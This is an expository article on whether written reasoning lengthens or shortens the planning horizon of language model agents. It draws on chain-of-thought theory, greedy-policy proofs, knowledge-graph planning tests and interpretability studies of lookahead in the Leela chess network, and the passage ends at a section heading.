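# Does written reasoning make language model agents more short-sighted or more far-sighted?

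## What planning horizon and myopia mean for a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a code repository or a web browser, and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary text before they act. Researchers disagree about whether this writing lengthens or shortens an agent's planning horizon, meaning the number of future steps that actually influence its present decision. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because "short-sighted" and "long-horizon" each cover several properties that can occur separately.

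### From text to action

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the network again. During a pass, the network holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every layer and token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this state as a running total that each layer adds to. Attention modules bring in information from other positions, and MLP modules transform the information already at a position.

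Written reasoning, also called chain of thought or thinking, is text that the model writes before its answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, each of which becomes input to the passes that follow. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a lot of this text, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a reward more likely.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes a few sentences about the likely cause and then a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software, which *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the harness, runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The next forward pass uses the task, the command and the file's contents, and often the earlier reasoning too, although some harnesses summarise or drop old material to save room. This loop doesn't require a plan. If the agent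 does plan, the planning happens in the text, in the hidden states (latent planning), or in both.

### The horizon in numbers

An agent might have to make a single choice between action A, which gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and action B, which gives nothing now and a reward of 10 two steps later. Lookahead means representing future states or moves and using them to choose the present move. Its depth here is the number of future steps the agent takes into account.

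At depth 0 the agent compares 1 with 0 and takes A. This is a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. At depth 1 the agent also counts the next step, where neither action adds to the score, so it still takes A. At depth 2 the agent looks far enough ahead to find the 10 and takes B. To do this, it must also include the 10 in the value of the choice that leads to it, an operation called value backup. An agent that notes the later 10 but still compares only 1 with 0 will take A.

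Reinforcement learning can also reduce the weight of future rewards, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the value of a course of action as the sum of its rewards, with the reward *k* steps after the first multiplied by γ^*k*. An agent with a factor near zero is short-sighted. Since A is worth 1 under any factor and B is worth 10γ², an agent that looks far enough ahead prefers B whenever γ exceeds about 0.32.

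| Depth of lookahead | Value of A | Value of B at γ = 0.9 | Choice at γ = 0.9 | Value of B at γ = 0.2 | Choice at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 0 | A |
| 2 or more | 1 | 8.1 | B | 0.4 | A |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a depth of 1 makes a mistake by its own standards, since it would value B at 8.1 if it looked one step further. An agent with a discount factor of 0.2 and a depth of 2 sees the 10 but still prefers the 1. More deliberation can correct the first agent's choice, but it won't change the second's unless it also changes how much that agent values later rewards.

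A discount factor corresponds to a rough number of steps. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a demonstration program for reinforcement learning agents, uses the "effective horizon", the number of steps that contain all but a small share of the available value. If that share is 5% and rewards are equal at every step, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 29 steps. A factor of 0.2 gives two steps, the present one and the next, so B's payoff falls just outside the horizon.

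### Four things called short-sightedness

A *myopic objective* gives no weight to anything beyond the present step or episode, an episode being one complete attempt at a task. In the standard example, from the essay *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in this episode and −10 in the next, and an agent with a myopic objective presses it. *Myopic training* gives an action no credit for its later effects. People often use one phrase for both the objective and the training, but the essay distinguishes the reward used in training from whatever the trained agent internally tries to maximise, and the two can differ. *Myopic computation* is a decision process that uses no information about later steps, whatever the objective. *Short-sighted behaviour* is the observable choice of A.

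Each can occur without the other three, although the cases take some building.

An agent can have a myopic objective and still look patient. For example, an agent might care only about its reward on the present step but not know which step it is on. In a variant of the button example, pressing lowers the reward by 10 on every step after the thousandth. If the agent puts more than a 10% chance on being past that point, pressing has a negative expected payoff, so it refrains. It has reasoned about effects on later steps, and its training may well have rewarded the total over all steps, but its goal still covers only the present step.

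A network can be trained to predict the moves of a player who always takes B, one move at a time, with no credit for what a prediction leads to. The network may still learn to compute delayed payoffs, because they explain the player's moves. If someone then instructs it to get the highest total, it may adopt that goal, look two steps ahead and take B. Language models start out with similar training, in which they predict the next token of human text.

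A lookup table is an easy way to make a program's computation myopic without making its goal or behaviour myopic. Suppose an engineer who wants the highest total payoff works out all the payoffs in advance and records in the table that B is the right choice when the options are A and B. The program then chooses correctly for that far-sighted goal. But nothing in the lookup refers to a later step, so the program would still take B if B's delayed payoff dropped to zero.

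An agent can look impatient because it holds a false belief. Suppose an agent has a far-sighted objective, was trained on total reward and looks two steps ahead, but wrongly believes that B never yields a reward. It will choose A, just as an impatient agent would.

Real systems often fall between the table and full lookahead. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulates a few steps and then adds a learned estimate of the value of everything after them, so even a short simulation can take distant goals into account. In one test environment, a version that simulated five steps did much better than one that simulated a single step, but a nine-step version ended up performing about the same as the five-step one. Because learned estimates can replace some lookahead, we can't tell how far ahead an agent looks from its choices alone.

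### Long tasks are not long plans

Execution length is the number of dependent steps a model can carry out correctly when it already has the plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured it with a task that needs no foresight. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Without written reasoning, even the best model in their first tests fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

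Small errors explain much of this. A model that gets each step right with probability *p*, and never repairs a mistake, completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. This probability falls to one half at about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99, and at about 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. Sinha and colleagues found that real models' accuracy per step drops as a task goes on, but the arithmetic still shows how a model can carry out tasks ten times as long by making fewer errors per step, with no change in its planning.

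METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" in another sense. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human working time, and finds the duration at which the predicted chance is 50%. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone, and a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

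METR's typical multi-hour task is to repair a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault. An agent might complete such a task with a planning horizon of only a step or two, by remembering what it has tried and responding well to each fault as it appears. A chess program can search many moves ahead yet be unable to complete any of METR's software tasks. The fast progress that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* is real, but it is not in itself evidence of deeper lookahead. The length of an agent's log is even weaker evidence, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

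### Reading a network, and interfering with it

Behaviour alone doesn't show how far ahead an agent looks, so researchers also examine its hidden states. They do this with a probe, a small model that extracts information from those states. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the hidden states at a chosen layer and label each with the fact they want to predict, such as the action the agent took three steps later. They then fit a simple classifier, often little more than a weighted sum of the numbers, and test it on states not used in the fitting. The accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews findings that probes can extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. He also describes a control for probes flexible enough to memorise their labels, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to random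 labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's.

A good probe shows that information is present in a network's hidden states, but not that the network uses it. Suppose an agent follows a painted line across a floor and reacts only to the tile beneath it. If its input includes a map of the whole floor, its hidden states may encode the map, and a probe could then predict a turn three steps ahead even though the agent never plans that far. As Barez and colleagues note, a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also pick up something that merely correlates with its target. This problem is acute in research on planning, because an agent's future actions often follow from its present situation whether or not it has thought about them.

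Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its hidden state by changing that state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the network's internal values, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the values at one place with the saved ones. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carried information about the landmark and the rest of the network used it. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information travels.

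Researchers can run the same experiment on the A/B choice, using one prompt in which B gives a reward of 10 after two steps and another in which B gives no reward. If copying a hidden state from the second run into the first changes the choice from B to A, the choice depended on information in that state about the delayed reward. An unchanged choice does not prove that the model ignored this information, because some networks have backup components that take over when a patch disables the usual one. A changed choice shows only the effect of information that differs between the two prompts.

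### Two hypotheses about writing

Writing may extend the planning horizon because a model has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a conclusion that forms near the top comes too late for the lower layers. Once the model has written the conclusion down, the next pass takes it in at the bottom and can build on it. An agent can note that B leads to 10, keep the note while it examines A, and then compare them. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could not manage even four steps of their task in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. The task measures execution rather than planning, but a model that loses a running total within four steps would probably struggle to add up the payoffs of a long plan.

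Written reasoning may also make an agent more short-sighted, because the model extends its text a little at a time and each addition has to be plausible given what precedes it. Once the model has written that A is a safe gain, every further sentence in favour of A makes A harder to abandon. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy and prove that such a policy can fall short of the best plan by any margin. They also tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by moving from fact to linked fact. Agents that chose step by step often began with a move that scored well but led nowhere useful. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the gap between these agents and agents with lookahead closed, which indicates that early commitment had caused it.

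Wang and colleagues' formal definition treats written reasoning as a "greedy policy", which is inherently short-sighted because it scores only the next step. That may not be a fair description of what models write, since free-form reasoning can name later steps, compare branches and take back an earlier judgement. But writing about later steps doesn't necessarily affect what a model chooses. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that wrote out moves several turns deep in a board game. They found that a formula without the deeper moves best predicted what the models then played.

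One could move B's payoff in the A/B example from two steps away to five, then ten, and record the longest delay at which an agent still takes B, with and without written reasoning. That delay should be longer with written reasoning if writing stores useful intermediate results, and shorter if writing makes the agent commit to its first plausible thought. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on what it writes about later steps, the delay should stay about the same, however many of those steps it writes down.

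## Theory: what written steps add and when they remain greedy

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes a longer input with the same number of layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step and no shortcut exists, a long enough calculation can't be done in a single forward pass. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how far written reasoning raises this limit, but that doesn't settle whether a model uses the extra steps to look ahead.

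### Calculations that outgrow one pass

The standard example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One can solve it by reading the string from left to right and keeping a single bit, which starts at 0 and flips at every 1. For the string 1011, the bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Every digit has to be read, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

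Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that rounds its numbers to a fixed precision cannot compute the parity of a long enough string in one pass. Such a pass can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can, and mathematicians have long known that these circuits cannot compute parity. With written reasoning, the model can compute it by writing the parity so far after each digit, because each new value depends only on the previous value and the next digit. More generally, a transformer with *T* written steps can simulate any circuit of *T* gates by writing the gates' values one at a time.

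How much writing a model needs depends on the length *n* of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that about log *n* steps add little. About *n* steps are enough to simulate any finite-state machine, which reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. A machine that tracks the parity bit, for example, has two states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. For an input of a thousand tokens, these three amounts are roughly ten written tokens, a thousand, and a million or more. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine and so run any algorithm (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

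One of these results concerns a problem close to planning, which is deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links. An agent faces this problem whenever it has to judge whether it can still reach a goal. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about *n*² written steps are enough for a transformer to solve it in general. They also showed that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers cannot do so with log *n* steps or none.

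The parity example overstates the limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, but they constructed a four-layer transformer that does so in a single pass, with fairly realistic components. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because the four-layer network calculates with exact real numbers. It can therefore detect a one-digit difference in a very long string, which a network with fixed precision would round away once the string is long enough.

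A task that counting can't solve is a better test. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and asked for the single rearrangement equivalent to the whole list. Models that wrote out the running result after every item were right every time, on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to chance, about one in 60. Models that wrote nothing could keep track of about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. They can handle more steps than they have layers because they can combine neighbouring items in parallel. So a model may well be able to work out a short plan in one pass, even if it can't do the same for a long one.

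All these theorems concern what a model could compute with the right weights, which training may not find. He and colleagues trained models to write down a running result only once every few items, and none got above chance. Limited depth can't explain all of these failures, since a four-layer model that can track 30 items in a single pass can also track two. The researchers also gave Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters a version of the task in words. The largest solved 62% of lists of four with its full reasoning, and no model got above 3% without it. But without reasoning, the models did just as badly on two easier versions that a single pass could in theory solve, so the theoretical limit doesn't explain their failure. Writing out steps seems to make tasks easier to learn, as well as making them possible to compute. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives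 a much more favourable learning guarantee for parity with intermediate steps than without.

Simulating a plan is often serial in this way because each future state depends on the one before, so written reasoning gives a model room for deeper lookahead. The model could use a thousand written steps to follow ten possible futures to their ends or to justify the first action it generated, and the theorems give no reason to expect one use over the other.

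### The case that reasoning stays greedy

The greedy policy that Wang and colleagues use to model step-by-step reasoning in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* is

π(*s*) = the action *a* that maximises r̂(*s*, *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*)),

where *s* is the present state, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that action *a* leads to, and r̂ is a score for that one move. In their proofs the agent has only û(*s*, *a*), a score for how good the step looks locally.

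Suppose an agent needs a refund record and has time to open only one of four folders and read the single file inside. Three folders have sensible names. The record is in the fourth, misc_old, and finding it earns a reward of 10.

| Folder | Score û for opening it | Score û for reading its file | Reward for opening it | Reward for reading its file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refunds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
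| payments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| customers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| misc_old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The greedy agent opens one of the sensibly named folders and earns nothing. Proposition 3.1 generalises this. If û(*s*, *a*) > û(*s*, *b*) for some pair of actions, then for any horizon *H* of at least 2 and any amount *M*, making the payoff reachable only through *b* gives a deterministic environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least *M*.

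Beam search can also miss the 10. It keeps the best *B* partial paths instead of one and ranks them by the sum of their scores so far. With *B* = 2, it keeps two of the three sensible folders and drops misc_old before anything reveals the 10. Proposition 3.2 shows that for every width *B*, the search fails in this way in some environment, and the proof uses *B* + 1 decoys. Even a beam with room for all four folders would rank misc_old last, because its scores add up to 0 and those of each other folder add up to 1.

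Lookahead solves the problem because the agent simulates opening each folder and reading the file, then adds up the rewards, which are 0 + 10 for misc_old and 0 + 0 for the rest. According to Proposition 3.3, there are environments in which every policy that relies on û alone earns nothing, while an agent with lookahead of depth *k* = 1 does as well as possible. Depth 1 here covers the current action and the next one, as in the A/B example. In the paper's appendix, *k* = 1 counts only the immediate reward, so the agent would need *k* = 2 under that definition.

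Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lookahead of *k* steps (by the appendix's count) can fall short of the best total reward by at least *R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋, where *R* is the largest reward for a single step, *H* is the number of steps, and the brackets mean rounding down. With *H* = 13 and *R* = 10, the possible loss is at least 40 when *k* = 2 and still at least 20 when *k* = 5.

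### FLARE and the knowledge-graph tests

Wang and colleagues built a planner called FLARE that combines lookahead with value backup and frequent replanning. At each state it meets, a language model proposes up to eight actions. The program then simulates 16 paths of up to three steps, and at each branch it follows the action with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + 1.4 √(log *N*(*s*) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)).

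*Q* is the average score of the simulated paths that went through this action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried the action there. The square root is a bonus for actions with few trials. A language model scores each complete path by comparing it with others. In the value backup, the program uses that score to update *Q* for every action on the path. After the simulations, the agent carries out only the best first action, observes the new state and runs the whole loop again.

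In the main tests, agents answered questions by following links such as "born in" through a knowledge graph, a network of facts. Every question came with a part of the graph that contained a correct route, so missing facts couldn't cause a failure. The researchers also identified traps, which were first moves that had a high local score but cut off the answer or made the route to it much longer.

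| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step at which the first error came | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Still reached the answer after that error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

On ComplexWebQuestions, one of the three sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8% for single-step choice to 66.5% for lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. FLARE kept improving with a larger token budget, but the single-step agents barely did. Beam search fell into traps most often but still beat single-step choice with 63.3% accuracy, perhaps because a wide beam keeps a workable alternative after a bad start. FLARE's remaining failures were mostly other errors, such as looping or stopping too early.

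### Is a local score short-sighted?

The propositions depend on what goes into û. If the agent had read a note about where old records go, and therefore gave misc_old a score of 10, it would choose correctly one step at a time without simulating anything. In reinforcement learning, the ideal score of this kind is called the optimal action value, *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. A policy that is greedy with respect to *Q*\* is optimal.

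Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume û contains future return. They prove that an agent can go badly wrong if its score leaves out the future, but they choose the environment after fixing the score. The same method could defeat any fixed ranking of actions, including one that took a week of careful thought. The propositions therefore don't show whether written reasoning produces a short-sighted score. If a model writes "old records usually end up in misc_old" and acts on it, its score includes something about the future. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls token-by-token generation "inherently myopic", but the order in which a model produces its output doesn't determine what information goes into each choice.

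In the proofs, the lookahead agent simulates further than its rivals and also reads the true reward, which û has no access to. It needs both advantages to win in the folder example. If it looks two steps ahead but adds up û instead of the reward, it gets 1 for each sensible folder and 0 for misc_old, so it fails like the others. If it sees the true reward but only for opening a folder, all four options come to 0 and it has no reason to pick misc_old.

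The experiments are fairer on this point because single-step choice, beam search and two-step lookahead all used the same scoring signal. Greater depth is therefore a plausible reason for the drop in trap rate from 55.6% to 23.6%. However, the researchers picked the traps from among the moves with the highest local scores, so a greedy agent's trap rate is high partly by design. They also attribute beam search's 71.9% to the way it adds up local scores, but two-step lookahead adds up the same scores. The difference must come from something else, such as which moves the beam discards or how far it searches before the agent moves. FLARE's further gain over lookahead is even harder to attribute to one cause, because FLARE simulates more paths, looks one step deeper and has a language model judge whole paths.

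The knowledge-graph tests used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which are now old and weren't trained in long reasoning. The best evidence about models with such training comes from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. There, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded on 77.4% of tasks. The planner FLARE, running on GPT-4o mini, succeeded on 77.8%, a difference of less than one task in 200. ReAct, a standard prompting method that alternates reasoning and action, reached 61.3%. Wang and colleagues themselves credit the trained policy with partial lookahead and partial value backup. It is unclear from the comparison whether the policy simulated outcomes in its text or had learned from experience which early moves lead to success. Either way, an agent that wrote its reasoning and used no external search did as well as the planner, which is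 hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning is greedy by nature.

### Does next-token training teach foresight?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to include future results when it scores a choice, because rewarding final success makes the early choices that led to it more likely. Ordinary language-model training rewards predicting the next token correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that this can prevent a model from learning to plan, even on a very simple task.

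The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms extending from a central node. For example, a star might have two arms, 3→7→2 and 3→5→9. The model receives the links in random order, along with the start 3 and the goal 9, and has to write the path 3, 5, 9. The only difficult token is the 5, because the model has to trace the arm back from the goal to choose it. After writing the 5, the model just follows the links.

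In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. When it predicts the 9, it already has the 5, so it can look up where the link from 5 goes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The model soon learns to predict every token this way except the first one after the start. Predicting the rest of the path then no longer trains it to trace an arm backwards, and the first step may become impossible to learn. When the trained model has to find a path by itself, it can only guess which arm to enter, so with ten arms it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

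To check the diagnosis, the researchers replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with a meaningless token during training, so that the model had nothing to look up. In some cases, models could then learn the correct method. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, but accepts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. It describes the idea that the same limits apply to more complex planning tasks as a conjecture.

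The argument is about a way of training, so it doesn't show that a system which produces one token at a time must be short-sighted. The exact probability of the next token depends on every way the text could continue, and a perfect predictor would put all its probability on the 5. With written reasoning, a model could also avoid this particular failure by first writing the path backwards, as 9, 5, 3. Each step is then a simple lookup, because every node on an arm has only one link leading into it, and the model can reverse the path to give its answer. It would still have to learn to work backwards, either from training texts that do so or from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The star-graph models weren't trained on such texts and had no room to write the backwards path before answering.

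### When a short horizon is the better choice

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that, computation aside, a longer horizon is reliably better only if the agent's model of the world is accurate. If the agent has estimated the model from limited data, a shorter horizon than the task calls for can lead to better decisions. With a longer horizon, many more policies can look optimal, so an agent with little data may overfit by choosing one that exploits errors in its model.

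They separate the discount factor that defines the task from the one the agent plans with, and prove an upper bound on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy. The bound is easier to read if one turns each discount factor γ into a number of steps, *h* = 1/(1 − γ), as many planners do. (This is a cruder conversion than the effective horizon, which gave 29 steps for a factor of 0.9.) If the task's own discount factor is 0.9, its horizon is 10 steps, and for an agent that plans with a horizon of *h* the bound becomes

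loss ≤ (10 − *h*) + *e* *h*²,

in units of the largest possible reward. The term 10 − *h* is the cost of ignoring the more distant future. The term *e* *h*² is the cost of trusting a faulty model, and *e* shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. In the table *e* stays the same at every horizon, which is a simplification, since in the full formula it grows somewhat as *h* does.

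| Planning horizon *h* | Bound with little data (*e* = 0.2) | With 4 times the data (*e* = 0.1) | With 16 times the data (*e* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.05 |
| 2.5 | 8.75 | 8.13 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The best horizon is 2.5 steps with little data, 5 with four times as much, and the full 10 only with sixteen times as much. These figures come from worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. No policy can lose more than 10 here, so a bound of 20 is uninformative.

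Experiments show the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of 100 steps. Agents estimated their models from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour. Even with the most data, the best discount factor for planning was on average below about 0.65, or roughly three steps. The researchers also tested a search program that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth again gave the best results, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. When planning is exact and the model is accurate, the only benefit of a short horizon is that it saves computation. The resulting loss in performance depends on the environment, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*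 identifies features of the rewards and transitions that keep this loss small.

The lookahead agents in the knowledge-graph tests simulated moves with the true transition function, so they avoided the risk of compounding forecast errors. A language model agent that writes out what a website will do after its next three clicks has to rely on its own estimates, and its third prediction builds on any errors in the first two. FLARE limits the damage from such errors by replanning after every action, but a bad forecast can still lead to a poor first action. If an agent's written plans stop after two steps, it may be unable to plan further, or it may be right not to trust its forecasts beyond that point. One could find out by giving it an accurate simulator and checking whether it plans further ahead.

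## Game-playing networks that look ahead without words

To judge what writing adds to a model's foresight, researchers need to know how far ahead a network can look without writing. Games such as chess are convenient for studying this because a search program can work out the best continuation of a puzzle, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network. A network that only plays chess also has no text to plan in, so any lookahead has to happen in its hidden states.

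### A chess network without its search program

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in a single position and gives a probability to every legal move. With one forward pass per move, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so it has a separate hidden state for each square at each layer. This lets researchers examine what the network stores at a particular square.

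Leela's developers trained this network on the results of searches guided by an earlier version. For each position, it learned to reproduce the search's final preferences among moves. This training is myopic in that it gives a move no credit for its later effects, but the search behind each example did look ahead. The network could match the search's preferences by learning to look ahead itself or by learning which kinds of move a search tends to favour.

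Jenner and colleagues looked for lookahead in puzzles where it was most likely to occur. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They dropped every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since a rule of thumb might be enough for those. They also dropped the ones that Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect to find the right continuation inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn, and losing the knight is worthwhile only because White's rook can then give checkmate from h4.

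Activation patching needs a second position to copy from, and here it had to differ from the first in a way that matters mainly to a player who looks ahead. The researchers generated many small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or moving a piece. They kept the changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on the weaker network. Then they copied hidden states from the altered position into the run on the original one, a single square and layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. (The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A fall of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%.)

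In the early layers, the square that mattered most was the one where the two positions differed. In the late layers, it was the square where the first move lands, g6 in the example. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands, h4, became important. Copying in that square's state from the other position at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same with the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. So Leela's choice of a first move depended heavily on information it held at a square where its own next move would land.

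They also traced how this information travels. An attention head is a unit that copies information from one position to another, and Leela has 24 of them in each layer. Patching head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger effect than patching any other. Its strongest link often ran from the third move's landing square to the first move's, carrying information about a later move to the choice of the current one. When the researchers cut that link by setting a single number to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links all at once had a much smaller effect.

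Another 78 heads seem to work out what a future move would lead to. Each links squares according to how a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" connects squares along ranks and files. If the third move puts a rook on h4, these heads could pass on what a rook there would attack. For puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect. This result is the hardest to explain by a rule of thumb about the present position, because the piece has not reached that square yet.

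Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given the first's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers had selected positions that Leela solves, so the 92% doesn't estimate how often Leela represents the third move in ordinary play. Cutting the link and blocking the heads provided better evidence than the probe, because those interventions changed Leela's choice of move.

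All these tests followed only the correct line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines, so they showed lookahead but not search. They also found no comparable effect at the square where the second move, the opponent's reply, lands. They suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

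### How many moves, and how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both open questions on the same network, using a further 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. A probe for the landing squares was less accurate for later moves. At the seventh move its accuracy was low, but still above that of a probe on an untrained network. The present move counts as the first, so the seventh is the player's fourth, six turns away. Leela's signal about future moves weakens well before that point, and "seven moves ahead" refers to the weakest signal a probe could detect.

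Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square changed Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, but the effect ranged from strong when the third and fourth moves shared a square to almost none when the fourth and fifth did. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three of those moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much.

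Leela therefore seems to have learned a mechanism that it can reuse at several depths, but that works better for some exchanges than others. Cruz acknowledges that this could be sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. The earlier averages probably overstate how much Leela looks ahead in chess generally. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before they filtered the set, and their results were weaker on the other puzzles.

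To test whether Leela considers alternative lines, Cruz picked 609 positions in which it gave a probability of about one half to each of two good first moves that led to different third moves. Patching the landing square of the *third* move in one line often raised the odds of the *first* move in the other. One would expect this if Leela works out both continuations and each supports the first move that leads to it. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution, partly because Leela's probability was already divided between the lines.

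Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a compatible result on a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with simpler, interpretable parts, then turned these parts down one by one to see which ones each candidate move depended on. The computations behind different candidates ran largely in parallel. If so, Leela compares several futures by building up support for a handful of moves side by side and playing the one with the most. This is more limited than what a search program does, since a search program can explore a promising line further.

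One of the positions Lin and colleagues studied has a checkmate in one move. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. The researchers traced the checkmate's low probability to computations about defence that were weighted too heavily.

### Solved in the middle layers, wrong at the end

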